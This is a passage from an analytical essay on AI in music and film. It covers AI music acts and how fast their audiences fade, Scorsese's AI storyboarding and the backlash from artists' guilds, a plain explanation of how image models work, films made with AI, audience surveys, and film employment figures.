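A running total can't go down, so fading interest shows up as slower growth. Juno Skye's total grew nearly eightfold in a few months, while Enlly Blue's barely grew, at least in the United States.

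Monet's weekly figures show a clearer decline. Luminate counted more than 7 million US streams a week in September 2025 and fewer than 3 million by March 2026. If listening keeps falling by the same proportion each month, it will halve about every five months and reach roughly a quarter of a million streams a week two years after the peak. This is only a rough guide, because declines often slow as casual listeners leave and fans remain, and new releases can push the figure up again. Even so, an audience of nearly 3 million streams a week after six months has lasted much longer than "fifteen minutes of fame" suggests.

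The Velvet Sundown fits DiCaprio's description better. The rock band had a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025, before it admitted to being a "synthetic" project, according to DW. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* later put the figure at 123,007, down 88%. But many people had listened to find out whether the band was real, and they had less reason to return once they knew.

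In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI country act Breaking Rust, reached number 1 on Country Digital Song Sales. That chart counts paid downloads, which few people buy any more, so a high position can make an AI act look more popular than it is. VICE mentions an AI-assisted song that charted that autumn with 1,000 downloads in a week. But many people were also streaming Breaking Rust. CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025) reported that the act had over 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, and by late February, about five months after its first release, it had 71.33 million US streams.

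In 2026 "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, apparently became the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, according to Stereogum. Its article *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) called the song a "genuinely terrible synthpop pastiche". AP's *Latin and country surge in the US* (2026) also reported that certain AI tracks were gaining popularity in the first half of the year. It's too early to say whether any of them will last.

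### "Through My Soul" and Adrian Younge's live version

Enlly Blue's "Through My Soul" is an unusual test of DiCaprio's claim because a band has recorded the same song. The Vietnamese songwriter Thong Viet is behind Enlly Blue, an AI singer presented as a woman. In October 2025, the act entered Billboard's Emerging Artists chart at number 44, and the song reached number 15 on Rock Digital Song Sales. By the summer of 2026, the song's YouTube video had more than 11 million views.

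Fast Company Middle East's *This AI-generated song got a very human makeover* describes how Adrian Younge, a composer and co-founder of the Los Angeles label Jazz Is Dead, came to record a song made by AI. He already knew that AI had made the song when he first heard it. He thought he could hear how the software had put it together and which influences it had used, and he found it soulless.

Younge was reluctant to spend so much time on an AI song, but he wrote out parts for his band, the Midnight Hour, and the singer Loren Oden. He told the musicians to play it as boldly as they could. Oden laughed at how many words the song packed into each line. They released their version in April 2026 and then played it at the Lodge Room in Los Angeles. After that show, Younge realised he rather liked the song. He said it "hit hard and was beautiful", and planned to play it on his tour of the Midwest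 and Europe.

He concluded that written music is only a blueprint. "If a human is not expressing the blueprint, it's not music," he said. On this view, AI can write a song worth playing, and a human performer can supply the humanity DiCaprio found missing. Voice conversion instead keeps a human performance and changes the voice.

Younge's change of mind is weak evidence that human players gave the song something it had lacked. He had spent weeks on it, and people often grow to like music they hear repeatedly. He had also rewritten the arrangement and asked for a more forceful performance, so he wasn't comparing the same music with and without people. The recording was also part of Played by Humans, a campaign by his label and an advertising agency to certify music that people have performed. A blind test with strangers would be better evidence.

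The original also contains more human work than the campaign's name suggests. RouteNote (2026), the blog of a music distributor, found album credits naming Thong Viet as composer, lyricist and arranger, along with another arranger and another writer. It isn't clear which parts they made and which came from the software. Nobody had contacted Viet about the new version, and Fast Company Middle East wasn't sure he knew it existed.

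Younge's version has had far fewer streams than the AI original, but this is weak evidence against DiCaprio because the original had a head start of at least six months and a popular video that YouTube could keep recommending. A better test of whether human performance helps a song last is the share of its early audience that each version keeps.

Enlly Blue, the act behind the original "Through My Soul", had 34.8 million audio streams worldwide in 2025. Most of its audience was probably outside the United States, so its slow growth there is weak evidence about listeners elsewhere. Its more recent audience is hard to measure because sources disagree about whether Enlly is the same project. RouteNote treated the two as the same and gave "Enlly" about 385,000 monthly Spotify listeners in September 2026. Fast Company Middle East lists Enlly as a different act, one of several that have covered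 the song, apparently also with AI. If RouteNote is right, the project still had a considerable audience almost a year after its chart debut.

### What a fair comparison would need

Most human songs fade too, and we hear about the exceptions. One exception is "Die With a Smile", by Lady Gaga and Bruno Mars, which came out in 2024 and was the most-streamed song of 2025, with 2.858 billion streams that year. Comparing Xania Monet with Lady Gaga would mostly reflect the difference between a newcomer and a star. Schomer found that the leading AI acts had about as many streams as typical emerging artists, so human newcomers with one sudden hit are a better comparison.

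For covers, a researcher could compare several hundred AI soul versions of rap songs with several hundred by human bands, all posted in the same month. She would pair each AI cover with a human one that had similar views in its first week, then check a year later what share of that early audience each still had. If the human covers had kept 10% and the AI covers 2%, DiCaprio's observation would look right. If both had kept 2%, AI covers would be fading no faster than human ones.

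She would have to treat takedowns separately. "Heart on My Sleeve" was still popular when it was taken down after two weeks, so she would have had to stop counting before it lost its listeners. Medical statisticians call such cases censored. When a patient leaves a trial early, they know only that the patient survived at least until that date. The standard methods assume that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. This is probably false for AI covers, because a record company is more likely to go after a cover that millions of people are playing. Takedowns may therefore remove the songs that would have lasted longest, and make AI covers as a group look more short-lived than they are.

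Deezer's new policy of deleting AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months is less of a problem, since those songs had already lost their audience. But it prevents listeners from rediscovering an old AI song, as they sometimes do with human songs after hearing them in a film.

Licensed covers may eventually provide better data. Spotify has an agreement with Universal that will let users make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of Universal's artists. Universal would have no reason to remove these, and Spotify could count how often people return to them.

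### Why AI songs might fade

Even if AI covers do fade faster, that may be because the joke works only once, not because they lack humanity. Human comedy songs and celebrity impressions have the same problem, so a researcher could compare AI covers with novelty covers made by people. If both faded equally fast, novelty would be enough to explain the fading.

AI covers also compete with a huge number of other AI songs. Suno told investors in 2025 that its users were generating 7 million songs a day, according to a document that Billboard obtained. Someone who enjoys a soul version of a rap song can immediately find another, and has little reason to replay the first. Each song could therefore be short-lived even if people listened to more AI music overall.

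Knowing AI made a song may put people off as well. Luminate asked Americans whether they would be more or less interested in listening to music if they knew generative AI had produced it. In May 2025 the "less interested" outnumbered the "more interested" by 13 percentage points, and by the end of the year the gap was 20 points. Luminate didn't ask people why. An AI song could lose listeners just because public opinion turns against the technology.

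The explanation most favourable to DiCaprio is that people stay with music partly because of the person who makes it. They go to concerts, read interviews and wait for the next album. He said that nothing anchors AI covers, and a living artist is an obvious anchor. Younge can perform "Through My Soul" for new audiences on tour, which Enlly Blue can't do in person. If so, AI songs would fade because they have no human artist, even if they sounded as good as a band's.

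A performer doesn't have to be real to keep an audience. Hatsune Miku, a cartoon singer whose voice comes from software built on recordings of a Japanese voice actor, has been popular since 2007 and fills concert halls as a projection. But fans write most of Miku's songs, and many fans follow particular songwriters, so much of the music still comes from people.

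## AI as a film-maker's tool, from Scorsese's storyboards to low-budget films

The mildest of DiCaprio's four claims was that AI could be an "enhancement tool" for a young film-maker. The best-known test of this claim so far involves Martin Scorsese, who is 83 and has directed DiCaprio in six features. On 2 June 2026 the German company Black Forest Labs announced that Scorsese was advising it. He had been using its image model, FLUX, to make storyboards, the series of pictures used to plan a film's shots.

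Blistein's *Absolute Cinema?* reports that Scorsese signed on in 2025, so the arrangement may already have existed when DiCaprio spoke to Time. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* adds that the investment firm BroadLight Capital introduced him to the company. Scorsese's manager, Rick Yorn, co-founded that firm and has also managed DiCaprio for many years. DiCaprio doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of this.

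### Whether Scorsese used FLUX on DiCaprio's film

Scorsese's next film, *What Happens at Night*, stars DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence. Both are also producers, according to the Czech Film Commission's *Apple Original Films' "What Happens at Night" from Martin Scorsese* (2026). If Scorsese planned it with FLUX, DiCaprio has produced a film that used generative AI.

Blistein reports that Scorsese did, and that the company's promotional video shows him doing so. Ruimy (2026), in *Martin Scorsese Is Embracing AI (For Storyboarding)*, repeats this account from The New York Times, which broke the story. But TheWrap and The Daily Beast both say it is unclear whether the software was used in making the film.

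On Black Forest Labs' page *Visual intelligence for cinema*, Scorsese says that he "recently tested this out on a scene", but he doesn't name the film. The video suggests that it may have been *What Happens at Night*, whose story takes place in a small, snowy European town. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) reports that he asks for a wintry town in Eastern Europe in the video.

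The dates also make this possible. World of Reel reports that the Prague shoot ran from 25 February to 2 April 2026, so Scorsese was already working with the company while he prepared the film. He probably used FLUX on at least one scene, but the session in the video could have been a demonstration with a scene he had already planned or shot. Nobody has said whether a generated picture influenced anything that will appear on screen.

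FLUX may not explain the speed of the shoot. Five weeks in Prague, with interiors to follow in New York, is very short for Scorsese, who spent seven months shooting *Killers of the Flower Moon*. But that film was an epic with a huge cast, and a story about one couple in one town should take less time however the director plans it.

### How an image model turns a prompt into a frame

Image models like FLUX learn by removing random speckle, or noise, from captioned pictures. Fortune (2023) reported that models of this type learn from billions of pictures.

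A single spot in a picture is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its brightness is 0.8, because it's snow, and the random noise for that spot happens to be −0.4. The developers choose a noise level t between 0 and 1 and combine the two:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2. The model receives the whole noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and must predict the noise minus the picture, which for this spot is −1.2. If it predicts −1.0, training adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. After enough training on many pictures, the model has learned a lot about how snow, roofs and faces usually look. This method is called flow matching, and FLUX's developers use a version of it.

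To make a new picture, the software starts at t = 1 with only noise and no picture to recover. The model still uses the prompt to predict the difference, and the software subtracts it. If our spot is at −0.4 and the predicted difference is −1.2, subtracting the whole difference at once would give 0.8, the value for snow.

At the start, nothing in the picture determines whether this spot will be snow or a dark doorway. If half of the plausible pictures have snow there (brightness 0.8) and half have a doorway (0.2), the model predicts the average, 0.5. Taking the whole step at once would turn the town into a grey blur, so the software subtracts only a small part of the difference, then runs the model on the result to get a new prediction. After a few steps, one patch is slightly darker than its surroundings. The model then predicts a doorway there, and later steps turn the patch into one. A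 few dozen steps usually produce a finished picture.

The prompt influences every step. Many image models make one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerate the difference. If the model predicts 0.5 for the spot without the prompt and 0.6 with "heavy snow", a guidance strength of 3 moves the prediction to 0.5 + 3 × 0.1, or 0.8. Stronger guidance makes the picture follow the words more closely, but the results can look garish and similar to one another.

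An image generator given the same words will draw a different town if it starts from different random noise. The doorway's position depends on that noise and on the many photographs of other streets used to train the generator.

A common complaint, which PetaPixel quotes from the Instagram page Reel Takes, is that these models are "pulling from images that are already there". Everything FLUX has learned about streets does come from pictures of streets, though it doesn't search an archive and paste pieces together. Such models also sometimes memorise pictures they were trained on. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion, an earlier model that several of Black Forest Labs' founders had worked on.

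### What the director decides in a single shot

In the video, Scorsese describes the town and the company's staff type the prompts, so even the wording isn't entirely his. The Daily Beast calls the result a medieval street. A director who wanted a similar frame might ask for "a couple with suitcases walking away from us down a narrow medieval street, snow, dusk, one lamp lit, seen from low down".

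| Part of the frame | What the director decides | What the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A narrow medieval street in snow | The roofs, doors and windows, and how far the street runs |
| Camera | Low, behind the couple | The exact height, the lens and where the frame cuts off |
| Couple | Walking away with suitcases | Their coats, their posture and the distance between them |
| Light | Dusk, one lamp | The colour of the sky, where the lamp hangs and what it leaves dark |

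Much of the right-hand column hardly matters in a storyboard, but the distance between the couple matters a great deal, because the audience of a film about a marriage will read something into it. No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI?* identifies the model in the video as FLUX.2, which can edit images as well as generate them, so a director who cares about the distance can ask for the couple to walk further apart. Under Ted Chiang's argument about choices, the director would earn credit through corrections like this, because each one replaces one of the model's choices with his own.

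If the director doesn't notice the distance between the couple in a generated frame, the crew may still take it as a decision about their marriage. Nobody would read the same gap between two stick figures in a pencil drawing that way. Because the generated frame looks finished, a cinematographer might also light the street to match a lamp that nobody had thought about.

Long before generative AI, Michael Chapman, who photographed *Taxi Driver* for Scorsese, worried that careful storyboards drain energy from the shooting. He said in an interview with Web of Stories that he loathed storyboards for this reason, but he made an exception for Scorsese's quick pencil sketches. If he was right, more detail doesn't always make a storyboard better.

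Still, the frame never appears in the film. The crew will build or find a real street, and two actors will decide how to walk down it. Under any of the philosophical definitions discussed earlier, a film planned this way is as much art as one planned with a pencil. The case supports DiCaprio's claim that AI can help without the art ceasing to be human, but it's an easy case, because the AI is used only to plan what audiences see. It doesn't support his more ambitious hope that AI would help someone do something "we've never seen before".

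### Scorsese's reasons

Scorsese says he has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and has always had trouble conveying what he sees in his head to the cast and crew. With FLUX he can show the production designer, the art designer and the cinematographer a picture to build on. He found this "creatively freeing", and he says it let the team work faster without losing quality.

Scorsese also sees AI as one more change in a medium that is only about 125 years old. He had already used 3D in *Hugo* and software that made his actors look younger in *The Irishman*. Mouriquand's *R-AI-ging Bull* reports that Scorsese said at the 2024 Berlin Film Festival that when technology changes so fast, the only thing to hold on to is "the individual voice", which could express itself on TikTok or in a four-hour film. This is close to DiCaprio's view that art has to come from a human being.

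Scorsese's most concrete example is the long shot in *Goodfellas* that follows the gangster Henry Hill through the Copacabana nightclub. The crew had to stage every small incident that the camera passes. In the video, quoted in *Oscar Directors*, he says that a tool like FLUX would have let him work out the shot much more quickly, with "less wear and tear on the crew". Storyboards could have shown where to put the waiters and tables, but they would have helped less with the timing, which is presumably what took the crew so long.

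Nobody has published figures for the time Scorsese saved, and he was speaking as a partner in the company that sells the tool. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach, told The New York Times that the partnership was "a great proof point that this works". The partnership shows only that one director found FLUX useful on a scene. To test whether it saves time, someone would have to give similar scenes to several directors, half using FLUX and half working with an illustrator, and count the days until the crew had what it needed.

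### The guild, Boots Riley and Karla Ortiz

A week after the announcement, the Art Directors Guild accused Scorsese of turning his back on the artists who helped him make his most memorable films. The guild is a union of nearly 3,000 storyboard artists, illustrators, production designers and others who work on the look of films. Its statement, which appears in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, opens with the pun that the business "is not in flux".

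The guild's first complaint is that Scorsese used AI for work that belongs to its members. The guild has a much better case about design work than about storyboard sketches, since Scorsese has always drawn his own. The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal* joked that the software was putting at least one Martin Scorsese out of a job. But a generated image of a medieval street contains far more than his sketches ever did, including ideas for architecture, materials and light. On a film of this size, a director would normally get those ideas from an illustrator working under the production designer.

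Scorsese himself gave the guild some support when he said in the video that the idea was "to make a film in your private room, in a way", and then translate it to a crew of 50 or 100 people. That would appeal to a director who struggles to explain himself, but to an illustrator it means the director has already chosen the pictures before asking anyone else for ideas. This may be why the guild called his endorsement a betrayal of cinema's "collaborative nature".

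The second complaint is about training data. The guild wrote that the software could work only because its developers had trained it on large amounts of copyrighted art, probably without permission or payment. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on several Marvel films, accused Scorsese of throwing every storyboard artist he had worked with "under the bus", since the models had probably been trained on their work. Ortiz had joined a lawsuit against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in 2023.

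Both Ortiz and the guild said "likely", because Black Forest Labs hasn't published a list of the pictures it used. Such a model needs so many pictures that their suspicion is reasonable, but it's hard to check whether any particular artist's storyboards are among them. The objection is about whether the company took the pictures wrongly, not how Scorsese uses FLUX, so it is as valid for a single private sketch as for a film made entirely with AI.

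Boots Riley, who directed *Sorry to Bother You* and *I Love Boosters*, argued that the tool is unnecessary. He posted his own storyboards, drawn with crude stick figures, and pointed out that they show a crew what he wants. This is a good answer to Scorsese's claim that he needs FLUX to communicate. But Riley later paid an artist to make more polished versions, so he evidently found the polish useful, and a director might now give that artist's job to FLUX. Riley also guessed, without offering evidence, that Scorsese's motive was money.

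A game developer who admires Scorsese made Riley's point more gently. Landymore quotes him in *Film Community Aghast as Martin Scorsese Extolls AI Startup*. The developer draws badly, and the *Taxi Driver* storyboards had encouraged him because he realized he could draw his ideas for his illustrators without drawing them well.

Scorsese's defenders replied that he was using AI to visualise ideas sooner, not to replace cinema, and that he wasn't asking anyone else to use it. The company promised to keep "human taste and craft at the center", in a post that Consequence reproduced. These replies address the fear that Scorsese would generate his next film with AI, but not the concerns of the guild, whose members work mostly before filming starts.

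*Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It 'Betrayal' of Human Craft* (Sances, 2026) reports that Scorsese hadn't directly rebutted the guild's statement by 12 June. His team arranged a private call with Dina Lipton, the guild's president, to say that he valued the people behind the scenes and didn't mean to belittle their work. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026), citing the gossip column Page Six, reports that the talks then stalled and a planned further meeting never happened.

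### Whether replacing an artist still counts as enhancement

Suppose a director uses FLUX to get usable frames of the snowy town in an afternoon, when an illustrator would have spent ten days drawing them from the director's notes. FLUX has enhanced the director's work by replacing the illustrator's. People on the two sides of this argument often seem to be describing the same case, one side from the director's position and the other from the illustrator's.

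Whether AI storyboarding takes someone's job depends on what the director would otherwise have done. Scorsese's use of the software takes work from an illustrator if he would have asked one to draw the town, but not if he would only have drawn his usual sketches. A newcomer with no money could not have hired an illustrator, so the frames are a clear gain for her, apart from the question of whose pictures trained the model. DiCaprio was talking about someone like her, and his claim is most convincing in her case.

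James Cameron, who sits on the board of Stability AI, has argued that the same tools need not put established artists out of work. He wants to halve the cost of visual effects by helping artists finish each shot twice as fast, so that they can move on to other things. Wages make up a large part of that cost. If every artist works twice as fast, a film with 1,000 effects shots needs half as many days of their work. To keep them all employed, studios would have to order about twice as many shots, on that film or on others. That could happen, since cheaper effects might make more films affordable, but Cameron can't guarantee that studios will order the extra shots.

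DiCaprio could accept that FLUX enhances a director and still regret what happens to the illustrator. But illustrators contribute ideas as well as labour, which is a harder problem for him. Saul Bass drew the storyboards for the shower scene in *Psycho*, and people still argue about how much of that scene is his and how much is Alfred Hitchcock's. If Hitchcock had generated the frames instead, the scene would have lost a contributor, perhaps the one who thought of the best shots, but it would still have met DiCaprio's rule, which requires a work to come from a human being but doesn't specify how many.

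Mouriquand quotes Steven Spielberg as saying that AI could save film-makers "a lot of legwork" on tasks such as scouting locations, but shouldn't have the "final word on anything creative". Scorsese's storyboards stay within that limit, because the designer and the cinematographer can change anything in them. The limit would help, but it is weak because a studio could follow it fully and still employ no illustrators, who seldom have the final word anyway.

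### Films that used a little generative AI

DiCaprio's claim was about people who, unlike Scorsese, can't afford illustrators. The early success story for them is *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), directed by Daniel Kwan and Daniel Scheinert, which cost roughly $25 million or less and won seven Oscars. A core group of about five people made most of its effects. AI did a small share of the work and had little influence on how the film looked, though Fortune credited it with making the effects better and cheaper. One of the artists, Evan Halleck, used Runway's software to cut objects out of their backgrounds in a scene with two talking rocks, which saved labour on a tedious job that artists otherwise do frame by frame.

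*The Brutalist*, which most audiences saw in early 2025, is a clearer case of generative AI in a finished film. Brady Corbet directed this three-and-a-half-hour story of a Hungarian architect in America for a little under $10 million, with a conventional cast and crew. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones learned their Hungarian lines, but some of the sounds are very hard for English speakers. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, recorded some of these sounds himself, and software from the Ukrainian company Respeecher blended his pronunciation into the actors' voices.

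When Jancsó described this in January 2025, many people online demanded that the film lose its awards. Corbet replied that the performances were completely the actors' own and that the software had changed only Hungarian dialogue. Reviewers had already praised the film highly, and that March it won three Oscars, including best actor for Brody.

The success of *The Brutalist* is some evidence that audiences won't always judge AI-assisted work as harshly as the readers in the label experiments did. Oscar voters had heard a great deal about the film's use of AI before they finished voting, and still gave Brody the prize. They also knew exactly how little the software had done, whereas a reader told only that someone used "AI as a tool" might assume it did much more. But nobody knows how many voters the controversy put off, and one film with an admired lead performance doesn't show how audiences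 will treat a newcomer's film.

Without Respeecher, Corbet could hardly have had two stars speaking flawless Hungarian on that budget, since such actors would have been hard to find at any price. The software didn't add anything new to look at, and if it worked, most of the audience didn't notice it.

### Films that generated nearly everything

Films made almost entirely with generative AI come closer to what DiCaprio imagined, and they have been received much worse. One exception is *Total Pixel Space*, a nine-minute essay film by the composer Jacob Adler that won the top prize at Runway's AI film festival in 2025. Its narrator wonders how many digital pictures could exist while a stream of generated images plays. For a square picture of about a million dots, each with one of 16.7 million colours, the number is about 7.6 million digits long. Nearly all of those pictures look like speckle,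 and an image model starts with one of them and turns it into one of the very few that look like something.

*Total Pixel Space* suits its method unusually well, because its subject is pictures that nobody took. It needed no actors or large crew, and a strange or inconsistent image doesn't spoil it. Runway, whose festival gave it the prize, makes video generators and had good reason to celebrate a film like this. The other entries had also used AI, so the prize doesn't show how the film would have done against shorts that people had filmed.

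*Love You* (2025), a romance in the Indian language Kannada, shows how cheaply two people can now make a feature. The director S. Narasimhamurthy and one AI specialist made the film, which runs about 90 minutes, for around a million rupees ($12,000), roughly an eight-hundredth of the budget of *The Brutalist*. They used software to generate the pictures, voices and songs. Nearly all the press attention was about how they made it, which suggests that people found little to discuss in the story.

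*Dreams of Violets* (2026) has a better claim to be a film somebody needed to make. Ash Koosha, an Iranian musician and director, used AI to generate the 75-minute docudrama about civilian resistance in Iran, and the Tribeca Festival in New York scheduled its premiere for 10 June. When people objected online, Tribeca's co-founder Jane Rosenthal answered that Koosha has family and friends in Iran, and that AI was "the only way in a two-month period" to tell his story his way. She said nobody would have complained if he had written a song or a poem about it.

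Rosenthal's first point is good. Koosha couldn't safely have filmed the protests in Iran, and a conventional reconstruction abroad would have needed sets, a cast and far more money. Animation was another option, which Marjane Satrapi and Vincent Paronnaud had used in *Persepolis* (2007) to show Iran after the revolution, but their film took a large team and years of work. Rosenthal's comparison with a poem is weaker, because a realistic generated scene, unlike a poem, might be mistaken for footage of a real event, especially once clips circulate without the title.

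The backlash against *Dreams of Violets* began before the premiere, so most of the people who complained can't have seen the film. They were reacting to a description, much like the people in the label experiments. Their complaints are evidence of hostility to the method, but very weak evidence about the film's quality.

Darren Aronofsky's AI studio made *On This Day… 1776*, a series of shorts about the American Revolution, with Time's production company and began releasing it in January 2026. Human actors supplied the voices, and software generated the pictures. Reviewers were mostly scathing, and many found the faces waxy and lifeless. Aronofsky had directed *Black Swan* and had far more help than a newcomer would, so inexperience can't explain the result. The studio had also chosen a difficult task for the technology, because historical drama depends on faces in conversation, where people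 notice small faults. Adler's essay hardly needed faces.

Screenings are a poor measure of approval for such films. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute AI-generated action film, debuted at Cannes in May 2026, but it played in the marketplace, where companies show films to possible buyers, and not in the festival's competition, where a committee selects the entries.

Kane Parsons, the young director with the biggest success of 2026, does not want to use generative AI. He was 20 when his horror film *Backrooms* became a hit. It grew out of videos he had begun posting online at 16, which he made largely alone with Blender, a free program for building and filming 3D scenes. Blender calculates how light falls on a wall, but the user decides where the wall goes. With this older software and a lot of practice, Parsons had already done what DiCaprio hoped AI would let a young person do. He told The Australian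 that he gets no creative enjoyment from generative AI and that using it "defeats the purpose entirely for me". He does want to include the look of careless AI pictures in a future film, as a subject of the film.

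## What audiences and film workers say, and what has happened to jobs

Many film-makers, including Kane Parsons, have spoken publicly about generative AI. Guillermo del Toro, the director of *Frankenstein*, went further than Parsons in October 2025, telling the American broadcaster NPR that he would rather die than use it. The Hong Kong actor Tony Leung objected in terms much like DiCaprio's in June 2026, and Digital Journal's *'There's no soul'* (2026) quotes him in its title.

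About a week before DiCaprio's interview came out, James Cameron told CBS that the idea of making up an actor's performance from a text prompt was "horrifying". But he wants AI to make visual effects cheaper. David Fincher seems to hold a similar view. *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (Welch, 2026) quotes him in November 2026 on using AI in a way that is still "based on real human beings".

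*Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (Dunn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Christopher Nolan recommended scepticism about AI, while George Lucas called it progress. Reese Witherspoon had gone further than Lucas in September 2025, when she told Glamour that women needed to be involved in AI because "it will be the future of filmmaking", according to TheWrap. Her prediction and career advice are compatible with DiCaprio's view that art has to come from a human being.

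The French director Kévin Mendiboure used generative AI to make *Catacombs*, a short film he had wanted to make for ten years. Ian Dean (2026) reports in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that it took 3,229 generated shots and 242 hours. Mendiboure thinks AI is the future of film, but he says the script is the most important part of any film.

Some directors who use AI still rely on human performers. *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* (Wency Chen, 2026) reports that the Korean director Hwang Se-jun found that an AI model couldn't get the details of piano playing right in his animated short. He had two pianists practise for a week, filmed them from several angles, and gave the footage to the video generator Seedance 2.5 as a reference. Chen also reports that another director, Park Sin-woo, thought a live-action version of his short could have cost 5 to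 10 billion won, or several million dollars. Hardly anyone would spend that on a short, so Park probably couldn't have made the film without AI, which supports DiCaprio's claim about tools.

At a film-industry conference that autumn, the director Eliza McNitt said that AI tools let her communicate "so much more clearly" with her crew, which was also Scorsese's reason for using FLUX. But the title of Loving's (2026) report on the conference, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, reflects the mood of the discussion. One speaker wanted to "unplug" Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer (an AI-made character that isn't a copy of any particular actor). So even people who make films with AI may object to replacing the cast. Established directors are also trying AI on a limited scale. Michel Hazanavicius, who won an Oscar for *The Artist*, used it for one major sequence of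 his First World War fantasy *The Third Hand*, according to AV Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer*.

These statements show that successful film-makers disagree, and that many object only to particular uses of AI. They don't show how common each view is, because reporters mostly ask famous people. Del Toro can refuse to use AI and still find work, but a junior editor may not be able to. Leung's use of the word "soul" doesn't settle whether AI films lack something. In *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that she went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how much humanity she found there (Thorbecke, 2026). She found in the films the quality that DiCaprio found missing from the covers, even though she knew the films were made with AI.

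### What surveys of audiences measure

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. Of these, 76% said it was extremely or very important, though 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. Most Americans evidently care about nominal authenticity, but people who want AI-made films to be labelled may still pay to see them.

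The research firm NRG asked Gen Z, the generation now in their teens and twenties, more directly about films in a survey for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of respondents considered it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, and respondents were also very suspicious of AI in posters and trailers, according to *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, from the Russian trade site Фильм Про. Young people use AI a great deal, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their objections.

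The NRG result is about main characters, where opposition is probably strongest. A viewer could object to a film with an AI-made heroine but not to one with an AI-made storm behind a real actress. Both films could be described as "made with AI tools", but few people would call the second one "made by AI". A pollster could test how much the wording matters by asking half of a sample whether they would watch a film "made by AI" and the other half about one "made with AI tools". The difference might be smaller than film-makers hope, since Raj and colleagues' readers judged AI-assisted stories as harshly as fully AI-written ones.

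What people say they would do is also a poor guide to what they do. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song. Yet most people who switched to Deezer in October 2026 already had one in their playlists, many probably without knowing it. These were different groups, so the comparison is rough. Abel and Johnson measured attitudes and behaviour in the same readers, and even those who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so.

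Hardly anyone has done the same for films. Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, told Cheng that when he watched Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August 2026, an animated segment looked wrong to him. He realised it was AI and found it "really off-putting". Roth later admitted using generative AI in some scenes, and many people attacked him for it online. Rampe was already in the cinema when he noticed, but his reaction might affect what he tells his friends or whether he sees Roth's next film. A survey about willingness to watch would have to follow people for months to detect this.

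### Film jobs since 2022

DiCaprio's fourth claim, in Zacharek's paraphrase, was that talented and experienced people could lose their jobs because of AI. A great many American film workers have lost their jobs since 2022. The official monthly count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) covers people on the payroll in film and video production, and leaves out cinemas:

| Month | Production jobs | Events |
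|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Last full month before the pandemic shutdowns |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Highest point |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Two months after the release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Production resuming after the strikes |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

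Production lost 103,900 jobs between October 2022 and February 2026, or 36%. More than half of that fall had happened by January 2023. AI can hardly have caused that early part, because ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022 and no video generator could yet make a usable film scene. The drop of 35,700 in January alone looks suspiciously large, and part of it may come from how the Bureau compiles the series. October 2022 was also the top of a boom, and compared with February 2020 the loss is 24%.

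The strikes explain much of the dip in 2023. Writers stopped work in May and actors in July, and about 48,000 jobs disappeared between April and October. Some 29,000 came back by the following February. But production then lost another 47,600 jobs over two years when nobody was on strike. AI video improved greatly in those years, so AI could have contributed most to this part of the decline. But studios were also making fewer series and filming more of their work abroad.

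More recent figures, which combine film with sound recording, show 337,400 jobs in March 2026, down from 350,700 a year earlier (TheWrap, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March*, 2026). The total was 321,700 in June (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026) and 328,400 in October. Employment seems to have leveled off at a low level rather than collapsed.

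In October the unemployment rate in the film and sound recording industries was 19.3%, up from 10.7% the month before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. Payrolls grew by 3,200 in the same month. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers, so it can jump a lot by chance. Early payroll figures can also be badly wrong. The Bureau's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* originally gave 392,000 jobs for November 2025, but by February 2026 the Bureau had cut this to 349,500. The newer figure isn't seasonally adjusted, but that can't explain a gap of 42,500.

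Payroll counts also miss freelancers, who do much of the work in film. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly index, *Employment for Information*, includes the self-employed and covers cinemas as well as production. It fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while payroll jobs in the same businesses fell by about 21%. Some people who lost a staff job may have gone freelance, and they would still count as employed in the index even if they now work half as often. The index fell by only 1.4% in 2025, so most of the decline came before then.

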